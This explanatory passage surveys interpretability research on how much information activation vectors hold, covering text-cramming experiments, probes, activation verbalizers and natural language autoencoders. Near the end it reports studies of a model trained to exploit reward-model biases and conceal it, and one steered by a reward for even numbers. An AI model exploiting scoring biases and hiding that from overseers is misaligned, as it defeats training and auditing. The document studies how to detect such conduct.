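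Weights alone may not be enough either. As one reader pointed out, the same weights could distinguish A from B in two different settings, and nobody can judge whether a classifier is safe without knowing what A and B are. The weights of Bushnaq's model could show that one direction retrieves a particular set of facts and shares an attribute with houses and economies. But one would still have to look at the inputs that activate the direction, or the words it helps produce, to find out that it represents elephants.

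## A 1,568-token text packed into one vector

The best evidence that a vector can hold a long description comes from experiments in which researchers choose a text and search for a vector that makes a language model produce it. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, found such vectors for passages of up to 1,568 tokens, more than a thousand words of English. The model's weights were the same for every passage, so the differences between passages had to come from the vector.

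### Searching for the vector

Kuratov and colleagues put one extra vector, initially filled with random numbers, in front of the vectors for the text's tokens. The model then predicted each token of the text from this vector and the tokens before it. For each text separately, an optimizer adjusted only the numbers in the extra vector, for up to 5,000 steps, to make the correct tokens more likely.

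The size of the vector limits how long an arbitrary text can be:

tokens ≤ (dimensions × bits per number) / log₂(vocabulary size)

A vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so it takes about 17 bits to specify one. A vector can therefore specify at most about 3,860 arbitrary tokens. A predictable text could in principle be longer, because each of its tokens takes fewer bits to specify.

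The 1,568-token text fits into one vector of 65,536 bits, but Kuratov and colleagues calculate that this vector takes up more disk space than the original text. By contrast, an ordinary compression method that uses a small language model's predictions shrinks the same kind of text to about a seventh of its size.

### What the weights contribute

A language model can predict many tokens of an English text without the vector, so the length of the text overstates how much information the vector supplies. Kuratov and colleagues therefore tested three kinds of text: old books, which the models had probably seen in training; fan fiction published after October 2024, which they could not have seen; and words drawn at random from a list of 100,000. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is the text's total surprisal without the vector minus its total surprisal with it.

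| Text | Longest text (tokens) | Additional tokens predicted correctly | Reduction in surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 1,568 | 1,094 | 4,866 |
| Fan fiction | 1,568 | 1,072 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 623 | 4,541 |

The model reproduced twice as many tokens of English as of random words, but the vector reduced the total surprisal by nearly the same amount in both cases. The token counts differ because the weights already predict English better than random words. Suppose a vector can supply 4,800 bits. If the model alone averages 3 bits of surprisal per token on English and 6 on random words, the vector can cover 1,600 tokens of English but only 800 of random words.

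More detailed results support this explanation. Each model reproduced texts whose total surprisal was below a limit specific to that model, regardless of length. For texts above the limit, the vector reduced total surprisal by a roughly constant amount. The models did no better on books than on fan fiction, so the weights contributed a general ability to predict English rather than a memory of the particular text.

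Kuratov and colleagues give the reductions in bits. If that unit is right, the vector for a book passage used about 7.4 percent of its 65,536 bits. However, the amounts per token fit later measurements better if the unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. The reduction would then be about 7,020 bits, or 10.7 percent of the vector's capacity. Either way, most of the nominal capacity goes unused.

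How much of the vector goes unused depends on the model. OPT-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B both have vectors of 2,048 numbers, but OPT reproduced 128 tokens of book text and Llama reproduced 512. Llama also reproduced more tokens of random words, 316 compared with 116 for OPT, so better prediction of English explains only part of its advantage. The weights therefore predict whatever is predictable and also determine how much of the vector the model can read.

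### All the dimensions, not one coefficient

The optimizer could set all 4,096 numbers in the vector. Along a fixed concept direction, the input can change only the coefficient, and a 16-bit coefficient has too few bits to specify an arbitrary token from Llama's vocabulary. The cramming results are evidence about whole vectors and don't affect the argument about single coefficients.

*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) tests how much depends on being free to choose the directions. It builds each vector from a constant vector and 256 directions, each multiplied by a coefficient. SmolLM2-1.7B reproduced 957 tokens on average when the optimizer could choose all of these separately for each text, and 742 when 50 texts had to share the constant vector and the directions and only the coefficients differed.

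The optimizer had fitted the shared directions to those 50 texts, so the directions could hold much of what was in them. The result therefore doesn't show that 256 coefficients are enough to hold a long text. When Tarasov and colleagues kept the directions fixed and searched for coefficients for 50 new texts, the average fell to 8.7 tokens. Directions designed for the purpose might do better, but these coefficients could hold very little without directions fitted to the text.

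### Getting every token right

Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as reproduced if the model predicted at least 99 percent of its tokens correctly when given the correct preceding tokens for each prediction. When a model writes on its own, it has to continue from its own mistakes. Tarasov and colleagues found that the few remaining errors were mostly in the first two tokens, where they can affect nearly all of the text that follows. In one set of runs with Llama-3.1-8B, vectors for 1,568-token texts scored 99.1 percent with the correct preceding tokens and 0.4 percent when the model had to continue from its own output.

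Their method, progressive cramming, avoids this by lengthening the text gradually:

1. Search for a vector that makes the model produce the first token.
2. Add the next token of the text and continue the search from the current vector until the model predicts every token correctly.
3. Repeat until the search fails within a fixed number of steps.

With this method, Llama-3.1-8B reached an average of 1,438 tokens and a surprisal reduction of 4,391 bits. Tokens that were more surprising to the unaided model tended to take more steps to add. The rank correlation was 0.59, and it was positive for all 50 texts, as expected if the vector has to supply only what the weights can't predict.

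Even these vectors were fragile, because the right token only had to score slightly higher than its closest competitor. Rounding differences between two ways of running the same model were enough to reverse the order, so the model reproduced only about 68 percent of the tokens when it wrote on its own. Requiring a clear margin, and concentrating the search on tokens that didn't yet have one, raised this to 100 percent but shortened the average text to 700 tokens. Several hundred tokens of English is therefore a safer estimate of what Llama-3.1-8B can write from one vector without help.

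### A text the model can recite but not use

If the vector described the text in the model's usual format, the model should be able to answer questions about the text. Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, independently found vectors from which Llama 3.1 8B reproduced all 60 English and Spanish passages in their main tests. But they could not get the model to do anything with the stored text except reproduce it. They suspect that other uses would require some further training.

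Tarasov and colleagues tested this more systematically. For each HellaSwag question, they made a vector that encoded the passage to be continued and put it in front of the passage. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 61.9 to 40.8 percent, where guessing would give 25. The model still had the original words, so an accurate description should have done no harm. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the score fell from 63.5 to 43.3 percent.

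These results show that the vector disrupts the model, which it could do even if it contained a usable description. A more direct test removes the words and leaves only the vector. SmolLM2-1.7B then scored 34.6 percent on HellaSwag, down from 52.4, and 30.9 percent on ARC-Easy, down from 68.7. On a harder set of science questions, it did no better than guessing. The model could apparently use only a little of what the vector encoded.

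On MMLU, the researchers usually gave the model five worked examples before each question. When they encoded both the examples and the question in the vector, Llama-3.1-8B gave no valid answers, compared with 63.2 percent correct normally. A random vector in the same position left the score at 62.7 percent, so the damage came from what the optimizer had done to the vector. The complete failure is less informative than it looks, because the optimizer had chosen the vector to make the model recite the prompt rather than answer it.

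To find out where the disruption happens, Tarasov and colleagues stopped attention heads from attending to the vector in selected layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Doing this in the first several layers restored the HellaSwag score to normal but made the model much worse at reproducing the text. Attention to the vector was far stronger in some later layers, yet blocking it in any one of them had little effect on either result. So the model needs the early layers to recover the text from the vector, and the vector interferes with normal processing in those same layers.

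The optimizer also seems to respond more to the exact tokens than to their meaning. The researchers lowercased everything after the first 64 tokens of a text, which changes many tokens but hardly any of the meaning. From that point on, the search took a markedly different path through the space of vectors.

Tarasov and colleagues conclude that a vector can make a model reproduce a text perfectly through "brittle steering", without encoding the text's meaning in a form the model can use elsewhere. They see finding a vector that does both as the central open problem.

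A vector can both steer a model and encode a text. If it makes the model produce one particular sequence of 792 tokens of random words, it must differ from the vectors for other sequences, so it carries information about which sequence it is. In terms of usable information, the vector has thousands of bits when the model recites the text, but very few when the same model has to answer a question. An activation vector from the middle of Pythia holds far less text, but its information about an athlete's sport is in a format that later layers already use.

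### Removing layers from the reader

Tarasov and colleagues also tested how much a vector's capacity depends on the model that reads it. They kept only the first few layers of several models, briefly trained the shortened models on ordinary text to repair the damage, and ran progressive cramming again. The table shows the average number of tokens reproduced.

| Model | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | All layers |
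|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 184 | 400 | not tested | 1,438 |
| Qwen3-8B | 119 | 180 | 304 | 625 | 774 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 50 | 241 | 404 | 455 | 335 |

The vectors for a given model had the same number of dimensions in every column, but more layers generally recovered more text from them. Tarasov and colleagues suggest that a model's width determines how much it can store in the vector, while its depth determines how much it can unpack. They describe the increase with depth as monotonic, but SmolLM2's first eight layers did better than the full model. The repair may have contributed, because the full model didn't get the same additional training.

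Deeper models may need less information from the vector partly because their weights hold more information about English, but another experiment shows that this can't be the whole explanation. The researchers replaced all the weights in SmolLM2's layers with random numbers, keeping only the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores. Without any repair, this model still reproduced 148 tokens on average, compared with 335 for the original.

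Random layers contain no learned grammar or facts. They apply a fixed but arbitrary function to the vector and the preceding tokens, and the optimizer found vectors for which this function produces the right text. Almost everything specific to the text must therefore have been in the vector. This is the clearest case in these experiments of content that the weights didn't supply, although the vector would be useless with any other set of random layers.

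Replacing the table that produces the token scores did more damage than replacing the layers, leaving only 34 tokens.

### Many vectors for the same text

Kuratov and colleagues repeated the vector search for the same 64-token texts from different random starting points. The vectors found for one text were often about as far apart as vectors for different texts, and hardly any two of them had a cosine above 0.8. In every case they examined, the model made errors somewhere on the straight line between two successful vectors.

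Even searches that start from the same vector can end at different ones. Tarasov and colleagues ran several such searches, varying only the size of the optimizer's steps. The searches moved in mostly unrelated directions and ended at vectors that worked equally well but were about one and a half times as far from each other as from the starting point.

This helps explain why so much of the nominal capacity goes unused. If 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different vectors all produce the same text, then 1,000 of a vector's bits determine which of these it is and carry no information about the text. Having so many vectors also means that no single one is *the* vector for a text, whereas one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet does have a Golden Gate Bridge direction. That direction came from activations that the model produces by itself on many inputs, while a crammed vector comes from an outside search that accepts any vector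 that produces the text. These experiments give no evidence that models pack texts this way when they read them.

### Writing the whole text in one step

In the experiments so far, the model could read each token before predicting the next, which gave its weights plenty of opportunity to help. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, took this opportunity away. They searched for two vectors, *e* and *m*, and gave the model the input

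*e*, *m*, *m*, *m*, …, *m*

with one vector for each token of the text. The model had to produce all the tokens at once, each at its own position, without seeing any of the others. The copies of *m* are identical, so only their positions can determine which token belongs where.

Llama-3.1-8B produced up to 724 tokens of English in this way and 512 of random words. The English was therefore about 1.4 times as long as the random text, compared with twice as long when the model wrote one token at a time. This suggests that the weights help less when the model can't read what it has already written. Passages the model had generated, which should be especially easy for it to predict, were not longer than other English texts.

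Only one of the two vectors has to be specific to the text. With Llama-3.2-1B, 256 texts of 256 tokens could share the same *m* with almost no loss of accuracy when the researchers kept each text's best result from ten attempts. Sharing *e* instead worked about as well. But with a single vector repeated at every position, the model got only 45 percent of tokens right in texts of just two tokens. Mezentsev and Oseledets suggest that one vector may mainly set how the model processes the other, which holds the text.

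These vectors were also less scattered than those of Kuratov and colleagues. Vectors for the same text were nearly always closer to each other than to vectors for other texts. Straight lines between vectors for the same text still passed through points that didn't reproduce the text, but curves at most 1.2 times as long avoided such points.

Some evidence suggests that the vectors reflect more than a list of tokens. Mezentsev and Oseledets had a model write several continuations of each of several passages, then found a vector for each continuation. Even after allowing for how similar the texts were, vectors were closer together when their continuations came from the same passage, although the vectors did not have to reproduce the passage itself.

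Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026), in *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, looked for meaning in the vectors by comparing those for paraphrases. On two-dimensional plots, paraphrases of the same text clustered more clearly by *m* than by *e*. They then tried to make *e* resemble a sentence embedding, a vector that another model produces to summarize a text's meaning. Pushing *e* weakly toward the embedding left the similarity close to zero, and pushing it strongly made the model much worse at reproducing the text.

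Bondarenko and colleagues got better results by requiring only that texts with similar sentence embeddings have similar *e* vectors, rather than prescribing where each vector should be. They compared six texts at a time. The vectors became noticeably better organized by meaning, and the model still reproduced the texts accurately. The vectors can evidently be organized by meaning and still encode the text, though optimizing only for reproduction does nothing to encourage that organization.

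## When the tool that reads a vector supplies the answer

A language model that reads a crammed vector supplies any English it can predict without the vector. The tools researchers use to find out what an activation vector contains can also supply answers that aren't in the vector. When a tool names Rosalind Franklin's profession from her vector, the profession may have come from the vector or from the tool.

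### Probes and random labels

A probe learns from labelled examples, and a powerful enough probe can learn the task itself instead of finding the answers in the vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes on vectors from ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it occurred, so "dog" might always count as a verb. Knowledge of English doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe has to memorize them word by word.

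| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task. But the probe with a hidden layer learned random labels almost as well, so its success on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo's vectors. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy on random labels to 80.6 percent but barely lowered its accuracy on real ones.

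In the control task, the vector only identifies the word, and the probe's weights supply the label. The probe's accuracy also depends on the vector, since the linear probe scored 71 percent on random labels with ELMo's first layer but only 65 percent with its second. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) likewise questions the assumption that the probe alone is responsible for success on a control task. The probe for athletes' sports in Pythia avoided the problem because the researchers computed it from the model's own weights.

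### Asking a second model about a vector

A verbalizer is a language model, so it knows a great deal before it sees any vector. Using one takes four steps:

1. Run the model under study, called the target, on a text and save one or more of its activation vectors.
2. Give the verbalizer a prompt that contains a question and a placeholder token for each saved vector.
3. While the verbalizer processes the prompt, replace its own vectors at the placeholders with the saved ones, or add the saved ones to them.
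4. Let the verbalizer write its answer as usual.

The verbalizer is often a copy of the target, sometimes with extra training in answering questions about vectors. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested verbalizers with and without this training on six types of fact, using Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbalizer. In one example, the target is given a phrase about the reverse of New Zealand's fifty-cent coin, and the verbalizer, which is not given the phrase, has to name the country's currency. As a baseline, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of Llama the text and the question, but no vectors.

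The table shows the share of correct answers. In the last column, the vectors still come from Llama, but the trained verbalizer is based on Ministral 8B, a model from a different family.

| Fact | Trained verbalizer | Untrained verbalizer | Text only | Trained, other family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Dish's country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
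| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

The trained verbalizer did better than the text-only baseline on athletes and worse on dishes, but on average they were equal. The untrained verbalizer did much worse, but it had the disadvantage of receiving only one vector per text instead of one per token. It also had an advantage, because the researchers tried inserting the vector at each of its layers and counted the answer as correct if any attempt succeeded. Its scores are also unstable, since running the same attempts one after another instead of in parallel raised its average to 0.49.

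The vectors must have supplied the country or athlete the text was about, because the verbalizer had no other source for it. Once the verbalizer had identified New Zealand, its own weights could supply the currency. A high score is therefore not evidence either way about whether the target had already retrieved the currency. In Pythia, the vector at the end of an athlete's name does contain the sport, even though a model that reads the name could also infer it.

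The drop in the last column shows how much a verbalizer depends on sharing a format with the target. The verbalizer based on Ministral wrote fluent answers, for example that paella comes from Japan. It did reasonably well on questions about how an assistant will express itself, the type it had trained on, but it couldn't identify what the vectors were about. Li and colleagues acknowledge that better training might solve the problem.

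### Recovering the text first

A trained verbalizer could succeed by reconstructing the target's input and then answering from the reconstruction. To test whether this would work, Li and colleagues separated the two steps. They trained a copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to write out the text that had produced a set of vectors from layer 15. Then they gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama.

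Reconstructions made with the vectors from every position scored 95 out of 100 on a standard measure of overlap with the original wording. Given these reconstructions, an ordinary Llama answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, the same as the trained verbalizer. It did better than the verbalizer on questions about dishes and worse on questions about athletes.

Reconstructions from a single vector were much rougher, with an overlap score of 13 for the better of two models. They often kept the structure of the text but replaced the details. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Answering from these reconstructions gave an average score of about 0.31. The untrained verbalizer scored higher, at 0.38, when it had many attempts, but only about a third as high as the reconstructions when it also had just one attempt,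 using one layer of each model.

This shows that the vectors hold enough information about the text for a method that reconstructs the text to succeed. These six tests therefore can't distinguish a verbalizer that finds facts in the vectors from one that finds only the names. The result doesn't prove that verbalizers work by reconstructing the text.

The answer can also come from the question. When Li and colleagues asked about the New Zealand coin and added that the official currency must be the shekel, the trained verbalizer answered that it was the shekel. When they suggested only that it might be the forint, the verbalizer correctly answered that it was the New Zealand dollar.

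### When the two models know different facts

To test whether a verbalizer's answers come from the target model or from the verbalizer itself, Li and colleagues trained the target on facts that the verbalizer had not been trained on. They invented 72 people, each with a country and a favorite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game, and trained the target on 500 short texts about each person. They then gave the target only "My name is" followed by a name, and asked the verbalizer for the person's attributes.

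The data has three versions. In the plausible version, Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, he comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, all names and attributes are made up, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and likes zephyrball.

On the country attribute, the trained verbalizer scored 0.72 with the plausible profiles, 0.03 with the shuffled ones and 0.00 with the fantasy ones. It also scored zero on every other fantasy attribute. The target had learned the fantasy profiles fairly well, completing sentences about them with an accuracy of 0.50 to 0.92, depending on the attribute.

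The researchers also scored the answers about shuffled profiles against the plausible profiles, which this target had never learned. The trained verbalizer's score for the country rose from 0.03 to 0.94. It was evidently guessing countries from names, and if the target had learned the plausible profiles, those guesses would have looked like accurate readings of it.

The untrained verbalizer seemed to do better on two of the shuffled attributes, scoring 0.24 for sports and 0.27 for board games. But an ordinary Llama scored 0.19 on both when Li and colleagues gave it the text and the same number of attempts. There are few popular sports, so repeated guesses often include the right one.

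In another experiment, the verbalizer also learned about a fantasy world, this time with 200 people and at most ten possible values for each attribute. The table shows the trained verbalizer's average over the six attributes.

| What the target had learned | What the verbalizer had learned | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible profiles | Nothing about these people | 0.33 |
| Shuffled profiles | Nothing about these people | 0.04 |
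| Fantasy profiles | Nothing about these people | 0.00 |
| Larger set of fantasy profiles | Other people in the same world | 0.24 |
| Nothing about these people | The fantasy world | 0.27 |

In the last row, the target was an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on the fantasy world. A faithful description of its vectors would have contained none of the right answers, yet the verbalizer scored about as well as it did with a target trained on that world. Guessing would score at least 0.10 because there are so few possible values, but the rest of the score must have come from the verbalizer's training. This is the clearest evidence in the study that a verbalizer can supply facts that the target doesn't contain.

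The zeros are harder to interpret because they could mean either that the target hadn't yet retrieved the facts by the end of the name, or that it had but the verbalizer couldn't read them. A linear probe on the larger fantasy set averaged 0.25 for people it wasn't trained on, which suggests the vectors contained some information about the attributes, although the test included only 40 people. The verbalizer also had no concept of zephyrball, so it may have had no weights that could turn the target's representation of that sport into a word.

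### Facts that only the target had learned

Other researchers have since built verbalizers that do recover such facts. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on about a million examples. Some were questions about an assistant's instructions, others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required predicting the words before or after the position of a vector. The researchers added each saved vector to the verbalizer's own vector at a placeholder, after giving it the same length:

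new vector = *h* + |*h*| × *v* / |*v*|

Here *v* is the saved vector, *h* is the verbalizer's own vector, and the bars stand for length. If *h* has length 10 and *v* has length 50, the formula divides *v* by five before adding it.

They made their own shuffled profiles of 100 people and trained copies of the target on them. The verbalizers had trained only with the original target, which had no information about these people. With three open models, accuracy on open-ended questions rose from about 5 percent without verbalizer training to about 14 percent with the full training set. With Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35 percent. Neither the text nor the verbalizer's weights linked these people to their attributes, so the additional correct answers must have come from the vectors.

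The accuracy is still low, given that the targets correctly answered over 80 percent of such questions when asked directly. But they did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so they may not have stored the facts in an easily usable form. Reading only a name also didn't require them to retrieve that person's favorite food.

A second test used 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to help a user guess a secret word without using it. The word didn't appear in the prompt or in the training texts. The verbalizer named the secret word from a model's vectors 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. As with the profiles, training had changed the target model's weights, and those weights then added information to its activation vectors that the verbalizer could use without having been given the secret.

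Verbalizers can still go wrong when the vectors contain relevant information. In a summary of the work, Anthropic describes a target that represents several facts about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. A verbalizer might make that inference itself and attribute it to the target. "Irish" is then usable information for a reader as capable as the verbalizer, but perhaps not for the target's remaining layers. Simple readers such as linear probes are less likely to make this mistake.

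### Rebuilding a vector from its description

When a verbalizer answers questions about a vector, it can guess from the question, and someone has to know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed the question in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their verbalizer receives one vector and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. A second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt vector is close to the original.

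Both models start as copies of the target, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the vector came from. They first train on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the texts behind the vectors, because otherwise the descriptions come out as nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean vector)

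A reconstructor that always produced the mean vector would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The summaries alone brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and further training raised it to 0.6–0.8 in three Claude models.

The descriptions often include invented details that fit the theme of the text. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general topic were right more often than claims about names or quotations. As training continued, the reconstructions improved, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same.

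This may be possible because the reconstructor adds information from its own weights. Suppose a vector contains components for Franklin, "chemist" and "British", but the description mentions only Franklin's name. The reconstructor has the target's early layers, so it can retrieve the fact that she was a British chemist and add those components itself. The rebuilt vector will then be accurate even though the description omitted two of the three components.

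False details can also improve the reconstruction. If a text is about a Korean dynasty, a description that names one of its kings gives the reconstructor a strong component for Korean history, even if the text never mentions him. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction most, but deleting false claims related to the text harmed it more than deleting unrelated ones. These were averages, and the differences were too noisy to tell whether any particular claim was true.

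A good reconstruction therefore shows that the description contains enough information for this particular reconstructor to get close to the vector. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can identify a vector in this way while describing it wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Chalnev, who developed the same method independently. Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right vector from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same vectors. Picking one of 1,000 candidates takes only about 10 bits, far fewer than a description of several sentences can hold.

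To check whether the two models had developed a secret code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor relies mostly on what the descriptions mean. The descriptions could still be false, because a false claim also keeps its meaning when translated. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that some reconstructions depended on false claims, and that reversing a claim can affect the reconstruction and the target's behavior to different degrees.

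A description that scores 0.6 to 0.8 can still miss something important. It leaves 20 to 40 percent of the variance unexplained, and a fact that changes the vector only slightly could be in that part.

### Checking where an answer came from

The simplest check is to give a model the same text and question without the vectors. If a verbalizer does no better, the comparison gives no evidence that it adds anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model with the full text would probably do well on all their basic tests, which they use only to compare versions of their own method. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes this check. One of its tests is to identify the native language of people who wrote essays in English. The researchers ask the target model the question in 32 wordings, with either the essay or the verbalizer's descriptions as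 the source, to confirm that the model can't simply state the answer from the essay.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) describe a test that asked why a target model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. A verbalizer scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last vector. With vectors from the last 50 tokens it scored 2.10, which was better than the target model did with the full text. A verbalizer can therefore look useless next to a baseline merely because researchers gave it too few vectors. Bauer and colleagues also trained verbalizers on questions that are hard to answer from the text so far, by splitting a model's written reasoning in two, taking vectors from the first part and asking about the second.

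Asking the same question repeatedly is a way to check for guessing. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues found that single answers were right 46.6 percent of the time. When they kept only the answers that at least eight of ten attempts agreed on, 94.3 percent were right, but only a fifth of the cases remained. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate a verbalizer's confidence and found that agreement among twenty answers worked best for free-form answers. But agreement can't show where an answer came from, since the verbalizer that guessed countries from names would probably have answered "Pakistan" for Mohammad Aziz every time.

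Giving the two models different knowledge is more informative. Researchers should test facts that the verbalizer lacks, which it can't supply, and facts that the target lacks, which it can't have put in the vector. Li and colleagues also suggest finding questions that the two models already answer differently and checking whether the target's vectors change the verbalizer's answer. A related method runs the original model and a further-trained copy on the same prompt, then subtracts the original's vector from the copy's, which removes much of what comes from the prompt. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to models trained to conceal a word, and the verbalizers recovered the word for most of the models.

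Without such a mismatch, even an impressive result can be ambiguous. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed supposed biases in the models that score AI answers during training. This target model had learned to exploit the biases and hide that it was doing so. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned the biases and sometimes the Oxford study, although it had seen neither during its training as a verbalizer. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the target, so it could have drawn this information from its own weights rather than from the vector.

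This hardly matters to someone auditing the model, since the audit uncovers the target's knowledge either way, but it is very important for deciding whether the Oxford study was in the vector. The vector clearly had some effect, because verbalizers for a later layer named specific biases without mentioning the scoring models. It might have contained a representation of the study, or only something that prompted the verbalizer to recall it.

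A causal test checks whether the target model uses what a description mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the target, Claude Opus 4.6, complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned rabbits, which suggested that the model was already planning its rhyme. They changed every "rabbit" in the description to "mouse", changed related words such as "carrots" to match, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors. They then added the difference between the vectors to the target's activation at that point. At sufficient strength, this eliminated "rabbit", and the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about equally often. Some completions were odd, however, and the intervention succeeded only about half the time.

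Since the new description contained the word "mouse", the added vector might only have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers told Opus 4.6 in a system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activation at the end of the reward formula. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. But the original tendency to give even numbers was fragile, and they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

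The reconstructor's weights determine which vector represents a change from "reward" to "penalty". These tests therefore show that the target responds to that change, and they support the parts of the description that the researchers edited, but not its other claims. A more demanding test replaces the target's whole vector with one rebuilt from the edited description. In the couplet, this had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the researchers used the layer in which earlier work had found the plan for the rhyme.
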